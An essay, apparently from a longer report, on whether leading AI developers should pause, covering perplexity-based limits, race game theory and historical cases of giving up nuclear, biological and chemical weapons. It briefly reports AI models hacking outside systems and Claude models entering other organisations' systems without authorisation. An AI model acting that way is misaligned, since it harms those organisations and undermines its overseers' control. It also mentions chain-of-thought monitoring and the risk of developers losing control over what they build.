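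Neither of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay seems to apply. OpenAI reported in September that its research agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that nobody else will soon reach the same point. OpenAI's chief scientist writes that no developer has solved alignment, so Anthropic cannot easily have strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk. Its policy therefore allowed it to continue in a situation in which people had once expected it to stop.

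A week later, a group that included Nobel laureates and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed a statement against Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, demanding that Anthropic stop this work immediately and push for a law requiring its competitors to do the same. Anthropic also wants such a law, and had announced in October that it would publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027. Aguirre and Anthropic disagree about what the company should do until the law exists.

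### Limits based on perplexity

On November 22 Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits until they could understand and monitor AI better, for example by inventing a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. The limits would be based partly on how well a model predicts text, as measured by its perplexity.

Suppose a model gives the next two tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, and its square root, 1/4, is the model's typical probability for the right token. Perplexity is the inverse of this, 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the logarithm of perplexity is −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*. Training a language model largely consists of reducing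 this number.

OpenAI published its own figures with the proposal, measured on parts of its internal code that the models had not trained on. The log-perplexities in the table come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The other columns are calculated from them, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
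|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects major new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

Perplexity is an attractive measure because it keeps falling steadily, while tests of particular skills become too easy and have to be replaced. A developer can also measure it during training. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mostly arise from better prediction, so a limit on perplexity could stop a developer before a dangerous ability appears, even one nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's record gives this some support, but it comes from one company and a handful of models, and the table doesn't show which abilities will appear at 0.70.

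Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes. Letting a model reason at length before it answers makes it much more capable without reducing its perplexity. Developers also measure perplexity on different texts, and may divide the same text into tokens differently. Splitting a text into twice as many tokens, while giving the whole text the same probability, halves the log-perplexity without improving the model. Nobody knows the lowest value that a model could reach, either. Near that floor, smaller reductions would correspond to larger jumps in ability, so an error of 0.02 in the limit could mean a large difference in ability.

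Because perplexity is averaged over all text, it can also hide what makes a model dangerous. A model trained without any virology might have almost the same perplexity as one trained with it. Perplexity doesn't measure whether a model obeys instructions, either. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, it kept the underlying base model, which had the same perplexity as before. A perplexity limit could still roughly limit how fast the industry advances, alongside tests for specific dangers.

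Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in a while". The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that Pachocki did not propose a value for the first limit or a date. No other developer had publicly agreed to a limit when Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) reported on the essay the next day. Giving competitors a clearer picture of its position was a real concession by OpenAI, but a small one compared with stopping.

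### Would stopping alone make things worse?

Anthropic and the signatories of the July petition both argue that a careful developer would increase the danger by pausing alone. Its less careful rivals would continue, and it would fall behind and lose the influence that a leading developer has over how safely others work.

Some rivals would very likely continue, since no leading developer has offered to stop for long and open-weight models are only months behind. But a developer that is five months ahead can still stop for almost five months before anyone overtakes it. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer and still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. However, Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research, and Anthropic's lead in hacking skills seems to have lasted less than five months. One company can pause for weeks or months on its own, but a longer pause requires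 its rivals to pause too.

Rivals' behaviour may also depend on what the leader does. A leader that keeps going pressures those behind it, and its published results show them what is possible. If several companies are racing mainly because the others are, a pause by one might lead the rest to ease off. Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns will become common relies on something like this. No leading developer has tested it with a long, public pause.

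The claim that rivals are less careful is convenient for whoever makes it. If two companies each continue because they believe the other is less careful, at least one of them is mistaken. Some evidence supports Anthropic's view that OpenAI is less careful. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal warnings months before its models began to hack outside systems. But Anthropic has reported four cases in which its own Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. The two companies probably differ less from each other in care than either does from a developer that publishes its weights with few safeguards.

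Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and laws in California and New York later took up the idea. OpenAI also copied Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators. But other companies could just as easily copy Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause.

A leader may also need the newest models to do useful safety research. Pachocki points out that reading a model's chain of thought became possible only through advances in reasoning. Amodei, by contrast, called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" in an essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and expected a year or two of alignment work to reduce the risk greatly. If that is right, a developer could stop training stronger models for a while and still have plenty to study.

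Even if every premise is true, whether stopping alone makes things worse depends on how much it raises the rival's risk. Suppose a careful developer's models have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless rival's have a 10% chance, and the two are independent. If both continue, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. If the careful developer stops, the chance falls to 10%, unless the rival becomes more dangerous as a result. Stopping alone makes things worse only if it raises the rival's risk above 14.5%. The numbers are invented, but they show that the argument against stopping alone works only if the careful developer has a large effect on its rival, and not merely if it is somewhat safer.

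### Two versions of the race

Axios described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. Whether that description fits depends on what a developer gains by racing while its rival pauses. The table shows one developer's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

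| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 4, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. A promise to pause does not help, because even a developer that fully believes its rival's promise does better by breaking its own.

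If racing alone is worth only 2, the best choice depends on the rival. Let *p* be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 3*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better when *p* is more than 50%. Game theorists call this an assurance game, where a believable promise can change the outcome. The required confidence rises with the value of racing alone. If that value is 2.5, pausing is better only if a developer is more than 67% sure that its rival will pause.

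Much of the dispute over a slowdown is about which of these games the companies are playing. Someone who expects the winner to gain lasting commercial or military power will put the payoff of racing alone at 4, while someone who expects the winner to lose control of what it builds will put it much lower, perhaps below 2. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the petition, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, which a company would gain little by starting alone. Anthropic's June proposal contains both views, since it warns of losing control and also says that whoever continues could inherit the lead.

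Trump and Huang would probably reject the table's payoffs. If AI is mostly beneficial and companies can handle its risks as they arise, both sides racing might be worth 3 each and both pausing only 1, so there would be no dilemma. Which payoffs are right depends on how dangerous the technology is, and arguments about the game cannot settle that.

The players may also disagree about the payoffs. A developer that values racing alone at 2 should still race if it believes its rival values it at 4, because it then expects the rival to race whatever anyone promises. One determined competitor, or one government that thinks in terms of victory, can therefore draw others into the race who would have preferred to stop. Each additional rival also lowers a developer's confidence that all of them will pause, possibly below the 50% it needs.

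Companies can raise that confidence by letting others inspect their work, although checking a pause across borders is much harder. A law would instead change the payoffs. If it took 1.5 points from any developer that raced, racing alone would yield 2.5 instead of 4, and racing against a racing rival would yield −0.5 instead of 1. Pausing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. Companies that refuse to stop alone can therefore sincerely ask a government to stop them all, though the law would work only on developers within that government's reach.

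## Countries that gave up nuclear weapons

Four states gave up nuclear weapons while other states kept theirs, whereas Anthropic and others argue that no AI developer can stop for long while its rivals continue. South Africa dismantled an arsenal it had built itself, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus let Russia take back the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Sweden, Brazil and Taiwan dropped their programmes before they had a bomb. Libya later did the same, but in an open bargain with its adversaries, and many people have drawn lessons from the subsequent overthrow and killing of its leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

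### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa began its nuclear explosives research for use in mining. F. W. de Klerk, the president who later gave up the weapons, dated the decision to build a deterrent to 1974 in his *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993). Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, dates the official change of purpose to 1977 (Stumpf, 1995).

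Both men give similar reasons why South Africa built the bomb. Portugal withdrew from Angola and Mozambique in 1975, and Soviet-backed Cuban troops arrived in Angola, eventually numbering 50,000. South Africa was fighting there and controlled neighbouring Namibia. Because of apartheid, other countries were refusing to sell it arms, and it could not count on anyone's help if attacked.

South Africa's engineers chose the simplest design, a gun-type device, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another to form a mass large enough for a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains the reaction, and a pilot plant near Pretoria raised this to 80% or more. NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear security, estimates that each device held 50 to 60 kilograms of the enriched uranium and would have exploded with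 the force of 10,000 to 18,000 tonnes of TNT, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to Stumpf, the whole programme cost less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million.

South Africa's government planned to use its nuclear weapons mainly to get American attention. At first it would neither confirm nor deny that it had them. If an invasion threatened, it would tell the United States privately, hoping that Washington would step in. If that failed, it would announce the weapons or test one underground. It never went beyond the first stage. In *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, Liberman (2001) judged the threat remote and the deterrent of limited use, which may have made the weapons easier to give up.

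By November 1989 South Africa had six complete devices, one of them suitable only for a demonstration, and the uranium core of a seventh.

### Dismantling first, disclosing later

In December 1988 South Africa, Cuba and Angola signed an agreement under which Cuban troops would leave Angola and Namibia would become independent. The Cold War was also ending. De Klerk took office in September 1989. Stumpf recalled that de Klerk told a small group of ministers and officials that he would end apartheid and dismantle the arsenal.

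The enrichment plant closed on February 1, 1990, and on February 26 de Klerk gave the written order to dismantle the weapons. He chose to take apart one complete device at a time, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999). Destroying half of every device first would have disabled the whole arsenal quickly, but de Klerk's method kept a deterrent in place until the last device was gone. The independent auditor, retired physicist Wynand Mouton, thought this method would also help the staff get used to the decision.

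South Africa began dismantling the first of its nuclear devices in July 1990. Technicians melted down the uranium, cut up or melted the sensitive metal parts and blew up the explosive ones. On July 10, 1991, with the work almost finished, South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members, apart from five recognised nuclear powers, promise to accept inspections and not to acquire nuclear weapons. The last of the uranium went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of September 5. Eleven days later South Africa signed its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

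South Africa did not tell the IAEA that it had had a bomb. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study of the foreign pressure on South Africa, quotes a November 1989 memo that proposed admitting to making weapons-grade uranium but not to making weapons. The NPT did not require members to disclose past programmes. Officials also feared that the world would treat South Africa like Iraq, where inspectors were then destroying a secret nuclear programme.

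De Klerk disclosed the programme to parliament on March 24, 1993, the day after officials finished destroying its documents. He said that rumours of a hidden stockpile were harming the country's nuclear exports. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), a brief written the next day, similarly concluded that he wanted to end foreign and domestic scrutiny.

### Checking that nothing was missing

Inspectors had been in the country since November 1991. An enrichment plant separates uranium isotopes without destroying any, so the uranium-235 that goes in should equal the total in the product, the depleted leftovers and any losses. In 1992 the inspectors found that these amounts did not match.

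A small error in measuring the uranium left over from enrichment can hide enough enriched uranium for a bomb. A plant that processes 100 tonnes of natural uranium starts with 711 kilograms of uranium-235. The plant must have made about 391 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80% if the leftover uranium averages 0.40% uranium-235, or about 453 kilograms if it averages 0.35%. The difference of 62 kilograms is more than enough for one South African device.

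The uranium left over from enrichment in South Africa filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 than the weapons-grade uranium did. It was worth so little, Stumpf explained, that nobody had measured it precisely. The inspectors therefore also used thousands of records of the plant's operation, shutdowns and chemical losses to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that they found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount was consistent with that estimate.

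After de Klerk's speech, weapons experts joined the team. They traced the bomb uranium through the records of the two organisations that had handled it and checked the numbers on surviving parts against logbooks from when the weapons were built. Other inspectors watched workers fill two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert with sand and reinforced concrete. The team counted a part as destroyed only if rebuilding it would be no quicker or cheaper than starting again.

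South Africa had kept no records of how it dismantled the demonstration device, or of the natural and depleted uranium it had used in experiments. The inspectors reported no indication that any sensitive parts had survived intact. The IAEA's *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation by the Minister* explained that this wording was careful because it was impossible to be categorical.

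The inspectors got this far only because South Africa let them visit any site and read the plant's records. Even so, the IAEA waited until its statement for 2010 to include South Africa among the countries where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. By then South Africa had accepted the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives the agency's inspectors wider rights.

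### Why South Africa disarmed

Officially, de Klerk said that South Africa no longer needed the weapons once Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was over, and that the weapons stood in the way of better foreign relations. The end of the war in Angola cannot be the whole explanation, because South Africa built another device in 1989, after the agreement on Cuban withdrawal, while de Klerk's predecessor, P. W. Botha, was still in power.

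Another explanation is that white leaders did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by Nelson Mandela's African National Congress (ANC). *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* treats the approaching end of white rule as the main cause. Babbage, in *White Elephants*, argues that the government destroyed the arsenal and joined the NPT to "tie the hands" of its successor. South African History Online reports that officials destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents, and that people later described this as an attempt to stop any future government from rebuilding the weapons. But destroying the documents also served the plan to deny that the weapons had ever existed.

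According to MacKinnon's (2025) book review, *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid*, the historian Robin Möser found no evidence for this motive in the archives or in his interviews, including one with de Klerk. The motive is still possible, since few officials would want to write it down or admit it. De Klerk's government left its successor the enriched uranium, but under international inspection, so an ANC government could not have used it for weapons without breaking the treaty.

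There is better documentary evidence that South Africa disarmed to end its isolation. Foreign governments had demanded for years that it join the NPT, but they were also punishing it for apartheid, so its leaders expected little relief from giving up the weapons alone. De Klerk removed this obstacle by giving up both apartheid and the weapons. At a cabinet retreat in December 1989, he said the country could hold out for another ten or fifteen years, but only under continued sanctions, sabotage and terror.

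The decision to end apartheid probably explains the disarmament better than the end of the war does. Peace made the weapons unnecessary, but de Klerk could still have kept them. Political reform opened the prospect of normal foreign relations, which a secret arsenal would have endangered. It also meant that his party would soon lose control of any weapons it kept. The surviving evidence does not show which of these mattered more to him.

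The US government lifted its main sanctions on the day South Africa joined the NPT, but all five of the sanctions law's conditions for lifting them concerned apartheid and political repression. Giving up the weapons brought more specific benefits, including an end to US nuclear sanctions and South Africa's return to the IAEA's General Conference. In *Disarmament dividend*, Möser (2025) adds that the country gained influence as an advocate for disarmament and helped secure the NPT's indefinite extension in 1995.

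South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons but kept a latent ability to build them again. About 1,000 people had worked on the programme, and they retained their expertise, though a 1993 law made it a crime for South Africans to help develop nuclear weapons. The country also kept enriched uranium for its research reactor, which makes medical isotopes. In 2015 it still had about 185 pounds (84 kilograms), according to NTI, and it has resisted American efforts to get it to give up the material.

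### The weapons the Soviet Union left behind

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with around 1,900 strategic warheads, the third-largest stockpile in the world, according to Snopes' *Did Ukraine Give Up Its Nuclear Power Through the Budapest Memorandum?* (2022). Strategic warheads are those on long-range missiles and bombers. Kazakhstan had about 1,400 of them and Belarus 81. All three countries also had shorter-range weapons, which Soviet and then Russian forces had moved to Russia by May 1992.

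None of the three could launch the strategic weapons on its own, because the codes and the command system stayed in Moscow. A December 1991 agreement required the Russian president to get the consent of the other three leaders before using the weapons, but they had no technical means of stopping him. Their position was similar to that of someone who has an encrypted copy of a model's weights but not the key.

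Ukraine had the best chance of taking control of the nuclear weapons on its territory from Russia. Its own troops guarded the sites, and its factories had built some of the missiles, so its engineers might in time have replaced the Russian controls. But it had no plant for enriching uranium or making warheads.

In May 1992 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the Lisbon Protocol, which obliged them to give up nuclear weapons and join the NPT. Belarus joined in 1993 and Kazakhstan early in 1994, according to OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*. Ukraine's parliament did not agree to join until November 1994, and then only on condition that the nuclear powers gave Ukraine security guarantees.

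Ukraine got better terms by delaying. The Clinton administration first took a hard line, but in 1993 it began offering partnership, more flexible aid and help in negotiating with Russia, according to Euromaidan Press (2014). Under a three-way deal signed in January 1994, Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in exchange for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States helped pay for dismantling missiles and silos. Kazakhstan and Belarus also received American money for dismantling. In 1994 the United States also bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan and flew it out of the country.

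The last nuclear warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995, and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996. Ukraine kept its missile engineers and its nuclear power industry, and Kazakhstan kept its uranium mines and a factory that made reactor fuel. In 2023 Russia announced that it was again stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus, under Russian control.

### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

On December 5, 1994, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States signed a memorandum with Ukraine in Budapest, and nearly identical ones with Kazakhstan and Belarus. The Ukrainian text, in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994), has six short points. The three powers undertook:

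- to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
- not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows;
- not to use economic coercion to subordinate Ukraine to their own interests;
- to seek immediate help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if it suffered or faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used";
- not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state;
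- to consult with Ukraine if a question arose about these commitments.

The Budapest Memorandum does not commit the United States, the United Kingdom or Russia to defend Ukraine. The three powers promised to go to the Security Council only in cases of nuclear aggression, and Russia can veto a resolution there. The memorandum contains no penalty for breaking a commitment. In its first five points, the powers only "reaffirm" commitments, because they had already accepted similar obligations elsewhere.

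In the English text, these commitments are "assurances", a weaker word than "guarantees", which in diplomacy usually implies a duty to defend. The titles of the Russian and Ukrainian versions use a word that normally means "guarantees", and all three versions are equally valid. Ukrainians could therefore read the title as the guarantee their parliament had demanded, but the six points are the same in each language. The document's legal status is also in doubt. Ukraine registered it with the UN as an international agreement in October 2014, but a year earlier American diplomats had said that Belarus's version of the document was not legally binding.

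Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, has argued that Russia promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but the first two points contain broader promises. In March 2014, Ukraine called for the promised consultations, but Russia did not attend.

### Was disarming a mistake?

Many Ukrainians now regret the bargain. The Kyiv Independent's *30 years ago today, Ukraine traded nuclear arms for security assurances* (2024) describes it as a decision that still haunts Kyiv. John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because Russia might try to reconquer it and no Western country would defend it. Both predictions came true, although Western countries have sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons and money. Bill Clinton, who signed the memorandum as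 US president, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about having persuaded Ukraine to disarm.

The opposing view is that Ukraine never had a usable deterrent to keep. It would have had to take control of the weapons from Russia, which might have used force to prevent this. It would then have had to build an industry to maintain them while its economy was collapsing. Warheads need regular servicing, and some contain tritium, a gas that decays by half in about 12 years. If Ukraine had refused to disarm, it would probably have lost American aid and faced joint pressure from the United States and Russia.

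The second view is more convincing about the choice Ukraine faced in 1994. People who regret the decision usually imagine Ukraine with working nuclear weapons in 2014, but it would have had to survive years of isolation while building them. That does not make the agreement a good deal for Ukraine. It received the fuel and money, but its security depended on Russia keeping its word after the weapons were gone.

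### Libya's unfinished programme

Libya had belonged to the NPT since 1975, so its secret weapons programme violated the treaty. France blocked the sale of enrichment equipment in 1973, and by 1992 Libya still had no working centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. Libya then turned to the black-market network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan and ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported.

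On December 19, 2003, Libya renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in a joint statement with the United States and the United Kingdom. Kile, in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological*, writes that Libya also agreed to limit its ballistic missiles to a range of 300 kilometres and to let international inspectors check that it kept its promises. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, wanted an end to years of sanctions. But the talks had begun in March 2003, as the United States was about to invade Iraq, and in October Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The renunciation was therefore less clearly voluntary than South Africa's.

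Libya was still far from a bomb. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, said his inspectors had seen no enriched uranium and no industrial-scale plant to make it, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya's Nuclear Update* (2004). His gut feeling was that Libya had been three to seven years from success. In January 2004 American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment out of Libya, including centrifuge parts and missile guidance devices.

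Libya had bought most of its nuclear technology, so it would have had trouble rebuilding the programme without imported parts. But it had also bought a warhead design, which can be copied as easily as a model's weights. Libya handed over what it said was its only copy, but in August 2004 inspectors still needed to verify that it had not passed the design to anyone else, according to Dawn's *Probe into Libya's N-plan not over* (2004).

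In return, the remaining sanctions ended in 2004, and the United States restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. The Arms Control Association noted that the IAEA's board reported Libya's breach of its inspection agreement to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The council praised Libya instead of punishing it.

Libyans rose against Gaddafi in 2011. The United States and its allies bombed his forces, and rebels captured and killed him. In NPR's *Giving Up Nuclear Weapons* (2017), the arms control expert Joseph Cirincione said North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, had learned that "if you give up your weapons, America will kill you."

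A nuclear bomb would not have protected Gaddafi from his own people, but it might have deterred the air strikes that helped them win. By ElBaradei's estimate, Libya could have had one by the end of 2010 if it could still obtain parts, which is doubtful because Khan's network collapsed in early 2004. Gaddafi gave up a programme that might never have worked and got about seven years of normal relations in return. Even so, the countries that had persuaded him to disarm later helped to overthrow him, and other leaders may care more about that than about how close Libya was to a bomb.

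| | Physically given up | What remained | Received in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six devices, parts of a seventh and two test shafts | Know-how, and enriched uranium under inspection | An end to US nuclear sanctions, a return to the IAEA's General Conference and diplomatic influence |
| Ukraine | About 1,900 strategic warheads, with missiles and silos | Missile engineers and a nuclear power industry | Reactor fuel, US money and security assurances |
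| Kazakhstan | About 1,400 strategic warheads and some 600 kg of enriched uranium | Uranium mines and a reactor fuel factory | US money and security assurances |
| Belarus | 81 strategic warheads | Little weapons expertise of its own | US money and security assurances |
| Libya | Centrifuge parts, missile parts and a warhead design | Limited know-how, and possibly copies of the design | An end to sanctions and normal diplomatic relations |

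## Biological weapons, chemical weapons and suspended research

South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs once the Cuban troops it feared were leaving the region. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, during the Cold War, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning these weapons while secretly expanding its own programme. Scientists who suspended research have faced a similar problem, because others were free to continue it.

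### The American decision of 1969

Biological weapons spread living organisms, such as anthrax bacteria, to sicken or kill people, animals or crops. In April 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird expected growing criticism of the American programme and asked for a review. That summer, President Nixon's science advisers recommended renouncing the weapons and destroying the stocks. The options in a November report were to keep lethal weapons, agents that only incapacitate people, or just a research programme. Laird wanted to keep only research for defence, and State Department staff recommended supporting him. On November 25 Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons. Wampler (2001) published the declassified papers in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*.

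The weapons worked in trials in the Pacific in the 1960s, infecting caged monkeys on barges far downwind. But a disease takes days to disable a soldier, and its spread depends on the weather. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, sent Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger studies arguing that biological weapons were risky and of little use. He also thought it was not in the United States' interest to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy.

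In February 1970 Nixon also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of stockpiling them. The army then destroyed its stocks, including 220 pounds (100 kilograms) of anthrax, in front of American and foreign journalists. The Pentagon planned to halve its spending on biological research to $10 million a year. Its scientists could still study offensive methods where defence required it, so the country kept some ability to rebuild its arsenal.

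In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that the CIA had kept a secret store of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. That amount was only a thousandth of what the army had declared, but the store's existence shows that a president could not be sure his own agencies had obeyed him.

### Why the Soviet Union did the opposite

According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, including standby production plants that together could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

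The Soviet documents that would explain the decision are still secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) therefore relies largely on interviews with scientists from the programme's civilian branch. They gave most of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, the country's top leadership. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and he wanted money for genetic engineering. He reportedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

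Some officials in the Soviet defence ministry thought that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case, since the US government had reached much the same conclusion. Supporters of the Soviet programme could reply that the Americans had only moved the work to companies and universities. Soviet intelligence chiefs probably knew this was false, but the KGB told weapons scientists that the American programme continued. When a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial.

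Until mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army also encouraged Soviet suspicions by using a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme had survived Nixon's order. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's view that false beliefs about American work may have led the Soviet Union to make far more anthrax. Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with former officials that the deception had not caused the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, because the deception may have enlarged a programme that would have existed anyway.

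The American renunciation failed to persuade the Soviet Union to follow, but that doesn't make it a mistake. Soviet leaders had run a biological programme since 1928, and the advocates of expansion justified it by pointing to an American threat, so a real American programme would have strengthened their case. The Soviet Union also never acquired a way to deliver the weapons to any part of the United States except Alaska, although the weapons threatened Western Europe and China. The United States lost little by acting alone because it didn't value the weapons much, whereas a leading AI developer that stopped training models would be giving up its main product.

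### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Russian and American researchers later traced the outbreak, which killed 68 people, to spores that had escaped from the laboratory, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Western governments learned the true size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

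In 1990 the Soviet Union still did not admit to its biological weapons programme. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) published internal documents about the cover-up. Britain and the United States protested in May 1990, and the next day the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. In August the foreign minister's talking points for a meeting with his American counterpart included the line "We have no biological weapons."

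President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, and Russia agreed to open its military laboratories. Talks on how to do so collapsed in 1996. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders, so nobody could tell whether offensive work continued there.

The treaty let other countries call the programme illegal once they had evidence, but that evidence came from an accident and a defector. In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring. The Bush administration doubted that inspectors could detect cheating, and worried that inspections would expose defensive research and companies' secrets. Its doubt about detection was reasonable, because the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

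### Chemical weapons and the value of a declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a verification system, which the biological treaty lacks. Each member declares its stocks of chemical weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declaration, watch the weapons being destroyed and continue to visit civilian plants that handle relevant chemicals. A member can also request an inspection at short notice if it suspects another of cheating.

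Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The United States had ten years to destroy its stock but took 26, partly because communities near the sites objected to burning nerve agents. OPCW (2023) confirmed on July 7, 2023 that the world's last declared stockpile had been destroyed. By then, inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes.

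But the inspectors can only watch a country destroy the weapons they know about. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. The next year, attackers in England poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. When the United States finished destroying its own weapons, it still suspected Russia, Syria, Iran and Myanmar of hiding stocks or programmes, and Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the treaty (AFP's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023)).

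Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people. President Bashar al-Assad renounced the weapons to avert American air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that the declaration was incomplete, with inspectors raising 26 issues that it did not explain. Inspectors also found that Assad's forces had used sarin and chlorine. In 2021 the treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights.

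The inspectors made much more progress after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. AP (2026) reported that Syria had declared 26 sites but the OPCW suspected about 100 more. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs, the first weapons destroyed in Syria since 2014. Nineteen of the 26 issues remained open. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reported in November that inspectors had just found more suspected equipment and that the new government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

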